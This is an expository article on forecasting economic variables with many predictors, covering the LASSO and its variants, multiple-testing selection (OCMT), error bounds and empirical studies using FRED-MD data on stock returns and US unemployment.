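# Forecasting with Many Predictors: the LASSO, Complete Subset Regression and Their Combination

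## Forecasting with many candidate predictors and few observations

Economic forecasters predict quantities such as inflation, employment growth or stock returns from variables whose values they already know, called predictors. Statistical agencies publish hundreds of candidate predictors, but the historical data are limited. Monthly US data that start in 1959 amount to roughly 800 observations, and many series are shorter. For a long time, forecasters who used time-series regressions kept to a handful of predictors and left the long lists to expert judgement and large structural models, as Stock and Watson (2006) recount in *Forecasting with Many Predictors*. Over the past three decades, econometricians have developed methods that use the long lists directly. These methods all address the same problem, which is that a regression with many coefficients fits the past well but forecasts badly.

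### The forecasting regression

Let $y_{t+h}$ be the target, $h$ periods after date $t$, and let $x_{1,t},\dots,x_{K,t}$ be the $K$ candidate predictors known at $t$. With every variable measured as a deviation from its mean, so that no intercept is needed, the forecasting model is

$$y_{t+h}=\beta_1x_{1,t}+\beta_2x_{2,t}+\dots+\beta_Kx_{K,t}+u_{t+h}.$$

The forecaster uses $T$ past observations to regress the target on predictors dated $h$ periods earlier, with a separate regression for each horizon, and then applies the estimated coefficients to today's predictors. Pesaran and Smith (2024), in *High-Dimensional Forecasting with Known Knowns and Known Unknowns*, call this the direct approach. The alternative is to model all the variables jointly and iterate the system forward one period at a time. That requires forecasting every predictor as well as the target, and a one-lag system in 122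 variables has 14,884 coefficients.

When $h$ exceeds one, direct forecasting uses target periods that overlap. For example, the twelve months from January and the twelve months from February share eleven months of growth. Successive errors $u_{t+h}$ are therefore correlated, and 200 overlapping observations usually carry less information than 200 non-overlapping ones.

A forecaster also needs a way to score errors. Ideally, the score would reflect the loss a bad forecast causes the person who relies on it, but that loss is hard to specify, so most of the literature uses squared error. The best possible forecast is then the expected value of the target given the predictors.

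### FRED-MD

Much of the research on US data uses a single public data set, *FRED-MD*. McCracken and Ng (2015) assembled its 134 monthly series, which start in January 1959 and are updated every month by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The series fall into eight groups: output and income, the labour market, consumption and housing, orders and inventories, money and credit, interest and exchange rates, prices, and the stock market. Each series comes with a code for how to transform it. Industrial production, for example, enters as monthly log growth and the unemployment rate as a monthly change, which removes trends that would otherwise distort a regression. The main purpose was to give researchers what McCracken and Ng (2021), in *FRED-QD*, call a "standardized example of a data-rich environment", so that studies with different results at least use the same data.

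The list changes slowly. The St. Louis Fed's *Changes to FRED-MD* records, among other changes, the removal of seven purchasing-manager series in 2016 at the request of the institute that produces them. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) counts 126 series and drops four that are irregular or incomplete, leaving 122. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026), which estimates trend inflation from the September 2026 edition, also has 122 usable predictors, over 671 months, which is a fairly comfortable ratio. The ratio is much less favorable in the quarterly sister data set, FRED-QD. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) uses 248 of its series over 252 quarters, from 1960 to 2022, so $K$ is about as large as $T$.

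The predictors also overlap heavily. For example, housing starts and building permits contain much of the same information. McCracken and Ng found that eight factors (unobserved common components that move many predictors together) account for 48% of the variation in all 134 series.

### Noise, bias and estimation error

Suppose for a moment that the linear model is correct. Write $f$ for the predictable part of the target, $\beta_1x_{1,T}+\dots+\beta_Kx_{K,T}$, and $\hat f$ for the forecast. Averaged over the samples that history might have produced, the squared forecast error splits into three parts:

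$$E(y_{T+h}-\hat f)^2=\sigma^2+(E\hat f-f)^2+E(\hat f-E\hat f)^2.$$

The noise variance $\sigma^2$ comes from events that no predictor helps forecast, so no method can reduce it. The middle term is the square of the bias, which is how far the forecast is off on average, for instance because it omits a relevant predictor. The last term is estimation error, which arises because a different sample would have given different coefficients and therefore a different forecast. The cross-products vanish because future noise is unrelated to the data used for estimation.

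Least squares on all $K$ predictors has no bias here, so its excess forecast error comes entirely from estimating the coefficients. If the predictors are uncorrelated and standardised to variance one, each estimated coefficient has a sampling variance of about $\sigma^2/T$. Each coefficient multiplies a predictor whose average square is one, so it adds about $\sigma^2/T$ to the expected squared forecast error, and all $K$ together add about $\sigma^2K/T$. With $K=50$ and $T=200$, this is about a quarter of the noise variance $\sigma^2$.

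That figure is slightly too low because it ignores chance correlations among the predictors in the sample. For normally distributed predictors and independent observations, *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) gives the exact excess as $\sigma^2K/(T-K-1)$. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) sets out the proof in a few lines. The coefficient errors have covariance $\sigma^2(X'X)^{-1}$, where $X$ is the table of past predictor values, and this inverse has a known average under normality. As $K$ approaches $T$, some combinations of predictors hardly vary in the sample, which makes the inverse very large.

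| Predictors $K$ (with $T=200$) | Rough excess error, $K/T$ | Exact excess error, $K/(T-K-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| 150 | 0.75 | 3.06 |
| 190 | 0.95 | 21.1 |

Both columns are in multiples of $\sigma^2$. At 100 predictors, estimation error exceeds the noise. Once $K$ reaches $T$, least squares can fit every past observation perfectly, including its noise, and when $K$ exceeds $T$, infinitely many sets of coefficients do so. Masini, Medeiros and Mendes (2021) use this problem to motivate penalised regression in *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting*. The data alone no longer determine a unique set of coefficients, so the forecaster has to add a restriction.

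Mourtada shows that if the coefficients may take any values, no method has a smaller worst-case error than least squares. No distribution of the predictors helps much either. With 50 predictors and 200 observations, the excess error is at least 0.33 for any distribution. A method can therefore beat least squares only by assuming something about the coefficients, for example that most are small or that most are zero.

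In economics such bets look reasonable, and part of the gain does not depend on their being right. Knox, Stock and Watson, in *Empirical Bayes Forecasts of One Time Series Using Many Predictors*, start from the classical result that least squares is inadmissible with three or more predictors, meaning that some other estimator never has a higher expected error and sometimes has a lower one. This is consistent with Mourtada's result, because the advantage fades as the true coefficients grow, leaving the worst-case error unchanged.

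### When a true predictor is worth dropping

The same arithmetic gives a rule for leaving predictors out. In the uncorrelated case, dropping predictor $j$ adds a squared bias of $\beta_j^2$ on average and saves $\sigma^2/T$ of estimation error. Dropping it therefore improves the forecast whenever

$$|\beta_j|<\sigma/\sqrt{T},$$

and the right-hand side is just the standard error of the coefficient. With $\sigma=1$ and $T=200$ the threshold is 0.07. A predictor with a true coefficient of 0.05 belongs in the correct model and still makes the forecast worse. Predictors near this threshold, with true coefficients about as small as their sampling error, are weak predictors. They are the main reason why the search for the right model and the search for a good forecast can part ways, a tension that Ng (2013), in *Variable Selection in Predictive Regressions*, calls unavoidable whatever the size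 of the model.

Forecasters don't know the true $\beta_j$, only their estimates. The obvious remedy, trying every subset of predictors and keeping the best, requires comparing $2^K$ subsets because each predictor is either in or out. That is about a quadrillion subsets for $K=50$ and about $5\times10^{36}$ for the 122 usable series in FRED-MD.

Computing time is the lesser problem, because even a faster search would select a model that fits best partly by luck. Suppose there are 50 uncorrelated predictors, all worthless, and $T=200$. Five of them chosen in advance would explain about 2.5% of the target's variance in the sample by chance. The best five of the 50 would explain about 11%, because the search selects the predictors whose estimated coefficients happen to be furthest from zero. On new data these five coefficients are pure error and add roughly $0.11\sigma^2$ to the squared forecast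 error, more than four times what five pre-chosen predictors would add.

Luck matters less if a few real predictors have coefficients many standard errors from zero, since those will be selected anyway. Economic data rarely contain such strong predictors. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, examined six well-known data sets from macroeconomics, finance and microeconomics, and found the data fairly informative about how large a model should be but much less so about which predictors belong in it. When predictors overlap, many subsets fit almost equally well, and a few extra months of data can change which one fits best.

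### Sparse and dense

A relationship is sparse if only a few of its coefficients differ from zero, and dense if most of them do. These terms can describe either the true relationship or a fitted model. The true relationship is sparse if the target depends on only a few of the candidates, while a fitted model is sparse if the method has set most of the estimated coefficients to zero. A sparse fitted model does not prove that the true relationship is sparse, because selection methods are designed to return short lists of predictors. By the weak-predictor rule, a short list can also forecast better even when every true coefficient is non-zero.

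Giannone and colleagues point out that sparsity also depends on how the predictors are expressed. If the target depends on the sum $x_1+x_2+\dots+x_{100}$, the true relationship is dense in the 100 original series. If those series are replaced with their sum and 99 other combinations, the same relationship has only one non-zero coefficient. Once a relationship is known, it is always possible to find combinations that make it sparse. Asking whether a relationship is sparse is therefore meaningful only for predictors fixed in advance, which are normally the series as the agencies publish them, after the standard transformations.

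### Scoring forecasts

Because a model can fit its estimation sample well by chance, econometricians compare methods with pseudo-out-of-sample tests. The researcher picks a date $t$, estimates the model using only data up to that date, forecasts $y_{t+h}$, records the error, and repeats the process one period later. The last observation available for estimation pairs the predictors at $t-h$ with the outcome at $t$. The estimation sample either grows at each step (an expanding window) or keeps a fixed length by dropping its oldest observation (a rolling window). Stock and Watson (2004), in *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors*, ran a large test of this kind, with 131 monthly series, 52 forecasting models and forecasts from 1974 to 2003.

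These tests are called "pseudo" out-of-sample because the researcher has information that forecasters lacked at the time. Agencies revise their figures, so a researcher who uses today's data to simulate a forecast made in 1985 gives the model numbers that nobody had then. *MACROCAST* (2026) avoids this by using the edition of FRED-MD available at each forecast date, and scores the forecasts against the edition released about six months after the target date. The archive begins in August 1999, so tests on FRED-MD that reach back to the 1970s must use revised data. Even with archived data, researchers know how history turned out, which can influence the methods they choose to test.

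Two summary measures recur. Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared forecast error, in the units of the target. Out-of-sample R² compares a model with a benchmark, often the historical mean or a regression on the target's own past values:

$$R^2_{\text{oos}}=1-\frac{\text{mean squared error of the model}}{\text{mean squared error of the benchmark}}.$$

The out-of-sample R² is zero if the model matches the benchmark and negative if it does worse. Negative values are common even when the predictors contain real information. Suppose 50 predictors truly explain 20% of the target's variance and the noise variance is $\sigma^2=1$. Always predicting the mean gives an expected squared error of 1.25. Least squares with 200 observations gives 1.34, so its out-of-sample R² is about −0.07.

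Results can also depend on the forecast period. McCracken and Ng forecast the growth of industrial production over the next twelve months with one factor and then with two. For forecasts from 1970 to 2003, adding the second factor cut the mean squared error from 21.14 to 14.25, an out-of-sample R² of 0.33 against the one-factor model. For forecasts from 1990 to 2003, it raised the error from 9.22 to 11.20, an R² of −0.21. Estimating one extra coefficient on several hundred months of data should raise the mean squared error by well under 1%, so the reversal must come from a change in the relationship or from chance, as the later period has only fourteen non-overlapping twelve-month spans.

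### A three-predictor example and four answers

Suppose three predictors are uncorrelated in the sample and standardised to mean zero and variance one, with least-squares coefficients of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1. Because the predictors are uncorrelated, each coefficient is the same whichever of the others the regression includes. If all three predictors now equal one, the least-squares forecast is $0.8+0.3-0.1=1.0$ above the target's mean. With $\sigma=1$ and $T=100$, each coefficient has a standard error of 0.1. The forecast uses all three estimates in full, although the first is clearly different from zero, the second very probably is, and the third could easily be noise around zero.

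Econometricians have proposed four main ways to do better. The LASSO selects a few predictors by adding to least squares a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients, which sets some coefficients exactly to zero. The second approach, which includes ridge regression and factor methods, keeps every predictor but limits its influence. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of squared coefficients, while factor methods condense the predictors into a few common components. Complete subset regression runs every regression that uses exactly $k$ of the $K$ predictors and averages their forecasts with equal weights. The fourth approach combines selection with averaging, for instance by using the LASSO to shorten the list and then averaging small regressions on the predictors it keeps.

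## The case for selecting a few predictors: the LASSO

Trying every subset of predictors takes too long and favours lucky ones. In 1996 the statistician Robert Tibshirani proposed a method that selects and shrinks in one step, the least absolute shrinkage and selection operator, or LASSO. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2T}\sum_t\left(y_{t+h}-\beta_1x_{1,t}-\dots-\beta_Kx_{K,t}\right)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^K|\beta_j|,$$

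where the first sum runs over the $T$ observations used for estimation. The first term measures how badly the model fits, and the second adds a cost of $\lambda$ for every unit of absolute coefficient. With $\lambda=0$ the method is ordinary least squares. With a large enough $\lambda$ every coefficient is zero and the forecast is the historical mean. Forecasters usually choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which a later section covers.

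Wang, Zhu and Yu (2020), in *Variable Selection in Macroeconomic Forecasting with Many Predictors*, describe the LASSO as a relaxation of the best-subset problem. Best-subset selection limits the number of non-zero coefficients. This count jumps by one as soon as a coefficient moves away from zero, so an algorithm has to compare combinations of predictors. The LASSO replaces the count with the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which changes smoothly except for a kink at zero. This makes the objective convex (bowl-shaped), so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill reaches the minimum.

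The LASSO penalty depends on the units of the predictors. A predictor measured in dollars has a coefficient a million times smaller than the same predictor measured in millions of dollars, so it incurs almost no penalty. Most software therefore divides each predictor by its standard deviation before estimating the model.

### Why some coefficients are exactly zero

Suppose a coefficient is zero and we move it a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that improves the fit. The fit term falls by about $\varepsilon$ times the absolute covariance between the predictor and the current residual, while the LASSO penalty rises by $\lambda\varepsilon$. If the absolute covariance is smaller than $\lambda$, the move makes the objective worse, so the coefficient stays at exactly zero. The squared penalty in ridge regression rises by only $\lambda\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible for small $\varepsilon$.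 Any non-zero covariance therefore moves the coefficient away from zero, so ridge regression almost never returns an exact zero.

Mei and Shi (2022), in *On LASSO for High Dimensional Predictive Regression*, give the general conditions that a LASSO solution satisfies. In the scaling used here, the absolute covariance between a predictor and the residual is exactly $\lambda$ if the predictor stays in the model and at most $\lambda$ if it drops out. The LASSO therefore leaves some predictable variation in the residual by design.

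If the predictors are uncorrelated in the sample and have variance one, the solution has a simple formula. Let $b_j$ be the least-squares coefficient on predictor $j$. The fit term then equals a constant plus $\tfrac12\sum_j(\beta_j-b_j)^2$, so each coefficient can be found separately by minimising

$$\tfrac12(\beta_j-b_j)^2+\lambda|\beta_j|.$$

For positive $\beta_j$ the slope of this expression is $\beta_j-b_j+\lambda$, which is zero at $\beta_j=b_j-\lambda$. That solution is positive only if $b_j$ exceeds $\lambda$. The same argument with the signs reversed covers negative coefficients, and between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ the minimum is at zero. The result is the soft-thresholding rule:

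$$\hat\beta_j=\operatorname{sign}(b_j)\,\max(|b_j|-\lambda,\,0).$$

In the three-predictor example, the least-squares coefficients were 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1. With $\lambda=0.2$ they become 0.6, 0.1 and 0, and when all three predictors equal one, the forecast falls from 1.0 to 0.7 above the mean. The LASSO removes the coefficient that looked like noise, but it also takes 0.2 off the largest one, which was eight standard errors from zero and needed no correction.

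### Coordinate descent

With correlated predictors no such formula exists, because each coefficient depends on the others. The standard algorithm, coordinate descent, applies soft-thresholding to one coefficient at a time:

1. Start with every coefficient at zero.
2. Take one predictor and subtract the current contributions of all the other predictors from the target.
3. Compute the covariance between the predictor and what remains, soft-threshold it by $\lambda$, and store the result as the predictor's new coefficient.
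4. Go on to the next predictor, and cycle through the list until the coefficients stop changing.

Suppose two standardised predictors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and covariances of 1.0 and 0.7 with the target, and let $\lambda=0.2$. The first update gives $\beta_1=1.0-0.2=0.8$. The second predictor's remaining covariance is then $0.7-0.5\times0.8=0.3$, so $\beta_2=0.3-0.2=0.1$. The first predictor's remaining covariance is now $1.0-0.5\times0.1=0.95$, so $\beta_1$ falls to 0.75, and $\beta_2$ then rises to 0.125. The coefficients converge to 0.733 and 0.133, whereas least squares would give 0.867 and 0.267.

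Forecasters need solutions for many values of $\lambda$, since they don't know the best one in advance. The algorithm starts from the smallest $\lambda$ that sets every coefficient to zero, lowers it in small steps, and begins each round from the previous solution. Wang and colleagues note that computing the whole sequence of solutions takes about as much computation as one least-squares regression. This keeps pseudo-out-of-sample tests computationally feasible.

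### What shrinkage costs

Soft-thresholding removes nearly all of the forecast error that worthless predictors add. With 50 uncorrelated worthless predictors, $T=200$ and $\sigma=1$, the LASSO with $\lambda=0.20$ adds about 0.0002 to the expected squared forecast error, while least squares adds 0.25. In most samples, no worthless predictor has a least-squares coefficient above 0.20 in absolute value, and when one does, only the excess over 0.20 enters the forecast.

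Now suppose five of the 50 predictors are useful, with true coefficients far from zero. The LASSO keeps them but shrinks each coefficient by $\lambda$, which adds $\lambda^2$ to the squared forecast error for each one. A common remedy is to use the LASSO only to select predictors and then run ordinary least squares on those it keeps. The expected results for uncorrelated predictors are as follows.

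| Penalty $\lambda$ | Worthless predictors kept (of 45) | Excess error, LASSO | Excess error, least squares after LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.08 | 11 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 0.14 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

A forecaster who knew the five useful predictors would have an excess error of 0.025. The LASSO forecasts best with $\lambda$ near 0.08, where it keeps about 11 worthless predictors alongside the five useful ones. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.20 makes it select almost exactly the right predictors but forecast much worse, because the extra shrinkage adds more error than the worthless predictors did. A forecaster who tunes the LASSO for accuracy should therefore expect it to keep some worthless predictors.

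Refitting by least squares removes the shrinkage and does best with a high $\lambda$, but only if the useful predictors are strong. If the five true coefficients are 0.15, about twice their standard error, the LASSO with $\lambda=0.20$ drops each of them in three samples out of four. The excess error after refitting is then 0.11, compared with 0.07 for the LASSO without refitting at $\lambda=0.08$. Refitting therefore removes the protection that shrinkage gives a forecaster who cannot tell weak predictors from noise.

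### The adaptive LASSO and the elastic net

The adaptive LASSO, which Hui Zou proposed in 2006, reduces the bias while keeping some shrinkage. It starts from a first-step estimate of each coefficient and divides that coefficient's penalty by the estimate's absolute value, so it shrinks large coefficients much less than small ones. In the three-predictor example, with least squares as the first step and $\lambda=0.04$, the thresholds are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.40, and the coefficients become 0.75, 0.17 and 0. When there are more predictors than observations, least squares can't be used for the first step, so forecasters use the LASSO itself or ridge regression.

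Statisticians have proved that the adaptive LASSO has the oracle property, meaning that in a long enough sample it finds the right predictors and estimates their coefficients as precisely as if the right predictors were known in advance. Masini and colleagues point out that these proofs assume every non-zero true coefficient is large enough to detect. A weak predictor's estimated coefficient is zero in some samples and well away from zero in others, so its distribution can have two peaks, and the usual standard errors are misleading.

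In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the adaptive LASSO selected many spurious predictors when the true relationship was very sparse. Forward selection, a much older method that repeatedly adds whichever predictor most reduces the squared errors, did better and came close to the best algorithm they tried, which was also the slowest.

The elastic net handles correlated predictors by adding a ridge penalty to the LASSO penalty, in proportions the forecaster chooses. If a data set contains the same series twice, the LASSO objective has the same value whether one copy has a coefficient of 0.6 and the other zero, or each has 0.3, so the choice is arbitrary. The ridge penalty squares the coefficients, so for a given total it is smallest when they are equal, and the elastic net therefore gives each copy the same coefficient. It also tends to give near-copies similar coefficients, which makes the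 forecast depend less on which one happened to fit slightly better.

### The error bound

Much of the LASSO's standing comes from a theorem about its forecast errors. Let $s$ be the number of predictors whose true coefficients are non-zero. Every worthless predictor has some chance covariance with the noise, typically about $\sigma/\sqrt T$ in size. With independent normal noise, the largest of $K$ such covariances is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log K/T}$, where log is the natural logarithm. A penalty of that size keeps nearly all the noise out of the model. It also shrinks each of the $s$ useful coefficients by about $\lambda$, which adds about $s\lambda^2$ to the squared forecast error. The total is of order

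$$\sigma^2\,\frac{s\log K}{T}.$$

Uematsu and Tanaka (2017), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Variable Selection with a Very Large Number of Predictors*, compare this bound with the $\sigma^2s/T$ that least squares would achieve if the forecaster knew which $s$ predictors to use. The factor $\log K$ arises because the forecaster doesn't know. It grows slowly, and little more than doubles when the number of candidates rises from 50 to 5,000. They also prove that the bound has the same order for several penalties that leave large coefficients unshrunk. Whatever their effect on selection, these penalties therefore don't make forecasts improve at a faster rate in long samples.

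When predictors are correlated, the bound needs a further condition. In Mei and Shi's version, rescaled to the objective above, $\lambda$ must be at least twice the largest chance covariance. The average squared gap between the LASSO's fitted values and the true predictable part of the target is then at most $16s\lambda^2/\kappa$. The restricted eigenvalue $\kappa$ measures how much combinations of predictors vary in the sample when most of their weight is on a few predictors. If two predictors are identical, their difference never varies, so $\kappa$ is zero and the bound no longer limits the gap.

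The bound is much more useful for showing how the excess error depends on $s$, $K$ and $T$ than for estimating its size. With five strong predictors out of 50, all uncorrelated, $T=200$ and $\sigma=1$, the condition requires $\lambda$ of about 0.4. The bound on the excess error is then 12.5, while direct calculation gives 0.8. The best $\lambda$ in the table reduces the error to 0.08. The bound also assumes that $s$ is small, or at least that a few predictors capture nearly everything. A later section discusses whether this holds in economics.

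### Forecasting well without finding the right predictors

The LASSO needs stronger conditions to select the right predictors than to forecast well. Suppose two uncorrelated predictors have positive true coefficients, and a third has a true coefficient of zero but a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. Suppose also that the sample is long enough for chance correlations not to matter. If the LASSO kept only the first two predictors, it would shrink both coefficients by $\lambda$, so the residual would still contain $\lambda x_1+\lambda x_2$. The third predictor's covariance with that residual would be $0.6\lambda+0.6\lambda=1.2\lambda$. This exceeds $\lambda$, so the third predictor enters the model. More data would not keep it out, because a longer sample permits a smaller $\lambda$ but the covariance shrinks in proportion.

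The LASSO would exclude the proxy if the correlations were below 0.5. The general form of this requirement, called the irrepresentable condition, limits how well the relevant predictors can together approximate any irrelevant one. Economic data sets with several measures of the same activity can easily violate it.

The proxy makes the forecast only slightly less accurate, raising the shrinkage error from $2\lambda^2$ to about $2.14\lambda^2$, because it stands in for part of what the shrinkage removed. Both errors go to zero as the sample grows and $\lambda$ falls, even though the model is wrong at every sample size. Masini and colleagues cite work by Lederer and co-authors proving that LASSO forecasts approach the best linear forecast under any pattern of correlation. The guaranteed rate is generally slower without the restricted-eigenvalue condition.

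### Dependent and heavy-tailed data

The early theory assumed independent, normally distributed errors, which economic data do not have. Errors in overlapping forecasts are correlated, volatility changes over time, and crises produce extreme months. These features affect the LASSO mainly through the largest chance covariance between a predictor and the noise, which $\lambda$ has to exceed.

Heavy tails make that maximum harder to control. With normal errors, increasing the number of candidates from 50 to 5,000 raises it by about half. If the products of predictors and errors have only four finite moments, a standard bound on the maximum grows with the fourth root of $K$, so the same increase could triple it. A safe $\lambda$ is then larger, which increases the bias. Dependence over time has a similar effect, because the sample contains less information than the same number of independent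 observations. For one class of dependent, normally distributed series, Uematsu and Tanaka set $\lambda$ larger than in the independent case by a factor proportional to $\log(KT)$, which makes the guaranteed rate somewhat slower.

The main results still hold under these changes. Medeiros and Mendes proved in 2016 that the adaptive LASSO keeps its oracle property in sparse time-series models with non-normal errors and changing volatility, even when the number of candidate predictors grows faster than the sample size. *Lasso Inference for High-Dimensional Time Series* (2020) derives error bounds for the ordinary LASSO under serial dependence and fat tails, and allows the model to be misspecified. Both results are about long samples, and an economist with 200 quarters of data cannot check how well they apply.

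### Persistent predictors

All these results assume stationary predictors, which fluctuate around a fixed mean. Many economic series are closer to random walks, which have a unit root, so every shock has a permanent effect. Some random walks are cointegrated, meaning that a particular combination of them is stationary. The logarithms of share prices and dividends are a common example, because the dividend–price ratio is more stable than either.

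*On LASSO for Predictive Regression* (Lee, Shi and Gao, 2018) analyses what happens when a forecaster puts all three kinds of predictor into one regression. A random walk covers a wide range, so the error in its estimated coefficient falls like $1/T$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt T$. The plain LASSO applies the same penalty $\lambda$ to every coefficient. A $\lambda$ suited to the stationary predictors is too small to remove irrelevant random walks, and a $\lambda$ large enough to remove them makes the estimates for the stationary predictors inconsistent.

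Standardising the predictors creates a different problem. The standardised LASSO multiplies the penalty on each coefficient by the predictor's standard deviation, which for a random walk grows with the sample size. The resulting penalty is too heavy for a cointegrated pair, because the useful information lies in the modest movements of the difference between the two series, while the penalty is scaled to the much larger movements of each series.

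The adaptive LASSO works better because its penalties come from a regression that includes all the series together, but it can still keep one member of an irrelevant cointegrated pair. Lee, Shi and Gao therefore run it a second time on the predictors it kept, a method they call the twin adaptive LASSO. In one of their simulations, with 800 observations, the adaptive LASSO kept one member of an irrelevant pair in 34% of samples, while the twin version removed both in almost 99%.

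They then forecast S&P 500 returns, less the Treasury bill rate, using 12 predictors and monthly data for 1945 to 2012. The table gives root mean squared errors, multiplied by 100, for models estimated on rolling ten-year windows with cross-validated penalties.

| Method | One month ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 4.34 | 52.5 |
| Least squares, all 12 predictors | 4.57 | 44.8 |
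| Plain LASSO | 4.31 | 40.0 |
| Standardised LASSO | 4.33 | 42.1 |
| Adaptive LASSO | 4.26 | 38.2 |
| Twin adaptive LASSO | 4.35 | 36.1 |

At one month, the best method has an out-of-sample R² of about 0.04 against the historical mean, and the twin version does no better than that mean. The gains at three years look large but rest on fewer than twenty non-overlapping three-year spans. The ranking also depends on the settings. With 15-year windows and a one-year horizon, the plain LASSO had an error of 17.2 and the twin version 20.6, because the adaptive methods failed to predict the recovery after 2008. The results support selecting from the 12 predictors over using all or none, at least beyond the shortest horizons, but they don't establish which version of the LASSO is best.

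### Forecasting US unemployment

Mei and Shi extended the theory to cases with more predictors than observations. They proved that the standardised LASSO remains consistent when the predictors include both stationary variables and random walks, provided that few of them matter, but found no such guarantee for the plain LASSO. If cointegrated predictors are also present, the standardised LASSO shrinks their coefficients to zero, though stationary predictors can capture some of the lost information.

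Their test was the US unemployment rate, with data from FRED-MD for 1960 to 2019 and forecasts for 1990 to 2019. They began with the 121 other series in the data set, both in raw form and after the recommended transformations. They then added the unemployment rate itself and four factors, and included four lags of everything, which makes 504 predictors. With 20-year rolling windows, the root mean squared errors one month ahead, in percentage points, were:

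| Predictors | Plain LASSO | Standardised LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| 121, raw | 0.614 | 0.145 |
| 121, transformed | 0.632 | 0.647 |
| 504, raw | 0.766 | 0.128 |
| 504, transformed | 0.238 | 0.133 |

A random walk with drift had an error of 0.154, compared with 0.149 for a regression of unemployment on its own past values. Relative to that regression, the standardised LASSO had an out-of-sample R² of about 0.05 with 121 raw predictors and 0.26 with 504. Least squares cannot be used with 504 predictors because each window has only 240 months.

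The plain LASSO fails because the raw series are measured in different units. Their standard deviations range from about 0.01 to over a million, and the plain LASSO mostly selected series with very large standard deviations, such as the monetary base and business inventories. Nine of the ten series the standardised LASSO selected most often came from the labour market, including new claims for unemployment benefit and the number of people out of work for 15 weeks or more.

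The 121 transformed series forecast poorly because most of them are monthly changes, which in any combination track a slow-moving level like unemployment badly, and because the set doesn't include unemployment's own past. When lagged unemployment is among the 504 predictors, the transformed data do almost as well as the raw data one month ahead. Three months ahead they do better, with an error of 0.212 against 0.245. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for standardising and for including the target's own lags, but weak evidence for using raw data.

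### Selection by multiple testing

The main alternative to the LASSO for selecting predictors is to test them one by one. Economists long distrusted this, because among 100 worthless predictors about five will pass a conventional 5% test by luck. Chudik, Kapetanios and Pesaran (2016), in *A One-Covariate at a Time, Multiple Testing Approach to Variable Selection*, corrected for this with a stricter threshold. Their procedure, OCMT, works as follows:

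1. Regress the target on each predictor separately, and compute the t-statistic of each coefficient (the estimate divided by its standard error).
2. Keep every predictor whose t-statistic exceeds, in absolute value, a threshold that rises with the number of candidates.
3. Test each remaining predictor again, now in a regression that also includes all the predictors kept so far, and add those that pass.
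4. When no further predictor passes, run one least-squares regression on all the predictors kept.

The threshold is $\Phi^{-1}\left(1-p/(2cK^{\delta})\right)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, $p$ is the size of an individual test, and $c$ and $\delta$ are constants. With $p=0.05$, $c=\delta=1$ and $K=122$ predictors, it is about 3.5, compared with 1.96 for a single test. The threshold grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log K}$, as the LASSO's penalty does, because both have to exceed the largest of $K$ chance correlations. OCMT does not shrink the coefficients it keeps, so it resembles least squares after LASSO selection more than the LASSO itself.

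The repeated rounds can find predictors that the first round misses. Suppose two predictors have a correlation of 0.5 and true coefficients of 1 and −0.5. On its own, the second has a covariance of $-0.5+0.5\times1=0$ with the target, so it fails the initial test. Once the regression includes the first predictor, a later round can detect the second one's effect.

One-at-a-time tests also select proxies. In the earlier example, the useless predictor has a correlation of 0.6 with two useful ones, so it is clearly correlated with the target and OCMT keeps it. *Model Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression using Boosting with Multiple Testing* (2026) proves that, in long samples, OCMT keeps such a proxy at any positive correlation, including mild ones at which the LASSO would drop it. OCMT's inventors guarantee only that the model contains all the predictors with detectable effects and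 no pure noise. It may also include proxies.

Chudik, Pesaran and Sharifvaghefi (2023), in *Variable Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regressions with Parameter Instability*, compare the conditions that the LASSO and OCMT require. The LASSO requires limits on how strongly predictors correlate. OCMT allows strong correlations but requires the number of proxies to grow no faster than $\sqrt T$. This condition fails if a few common factors drive most of the predictors, because nearly every series is then a proxy. Pesaran and Smith describe a generalised version of OCMT that first removes the common factors.

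OCMT also separates selection from estimation, which helps if relationships change over time. A forecaster can select predictors on the full sample, then give recent observations more weight when estimating the coefficients. Chudik, Pesaran and Sharifvaghefi found that this worked better than weighting the observations at both stages. Overall, OCMT beat the LASSO and the adaptive LASSO in forecasts of 28 US share prices, output growth in 33 countries and euro-area growth.

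Much of this favourable evidence comes from the method's developers. Núñez and Otero (2021), in *A one covariate at a time, multiple testing approach to variable selection*, used different software to closely reproduce the key results of the version published in *Econometrica* in 2018. This confirms the calculations but does not test the method on new data. *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting* (2026) reports that no method was consistently best in earlier comparisons, but that OCMT often made fewer false selections with similar or lower forecast errors.

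### Unstable selection among correlated predictors

Critics of selection object that it is unstable when predictors overlap. Suppose two predictors have a correlation of 0.95 and matter equally, each has a covariance of about 0.5 with the target, and $\lambda=0.1$. The conditions for a LASSO solution then imply that one of them drops out if their sample covariances with the target differ by more than about 0.02. With $T=200$ and $\sigma=1$, chance alone produces a difference that large in more than a third of samples, and either predictor is equally likely to be the one dropped.

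The same thing happens in practice. In the S&P 500 study by Lee and colleagues, the selected predictors changed from one estimation window to the next. In the unemployment forecasts by Mei and Shi, the standardised LASSO selected new benefit claims and two counts of unemployed people in all 360 monthly re-estimations, but it selected its tenth most frequent choice, building permits in the western states, in only 200.

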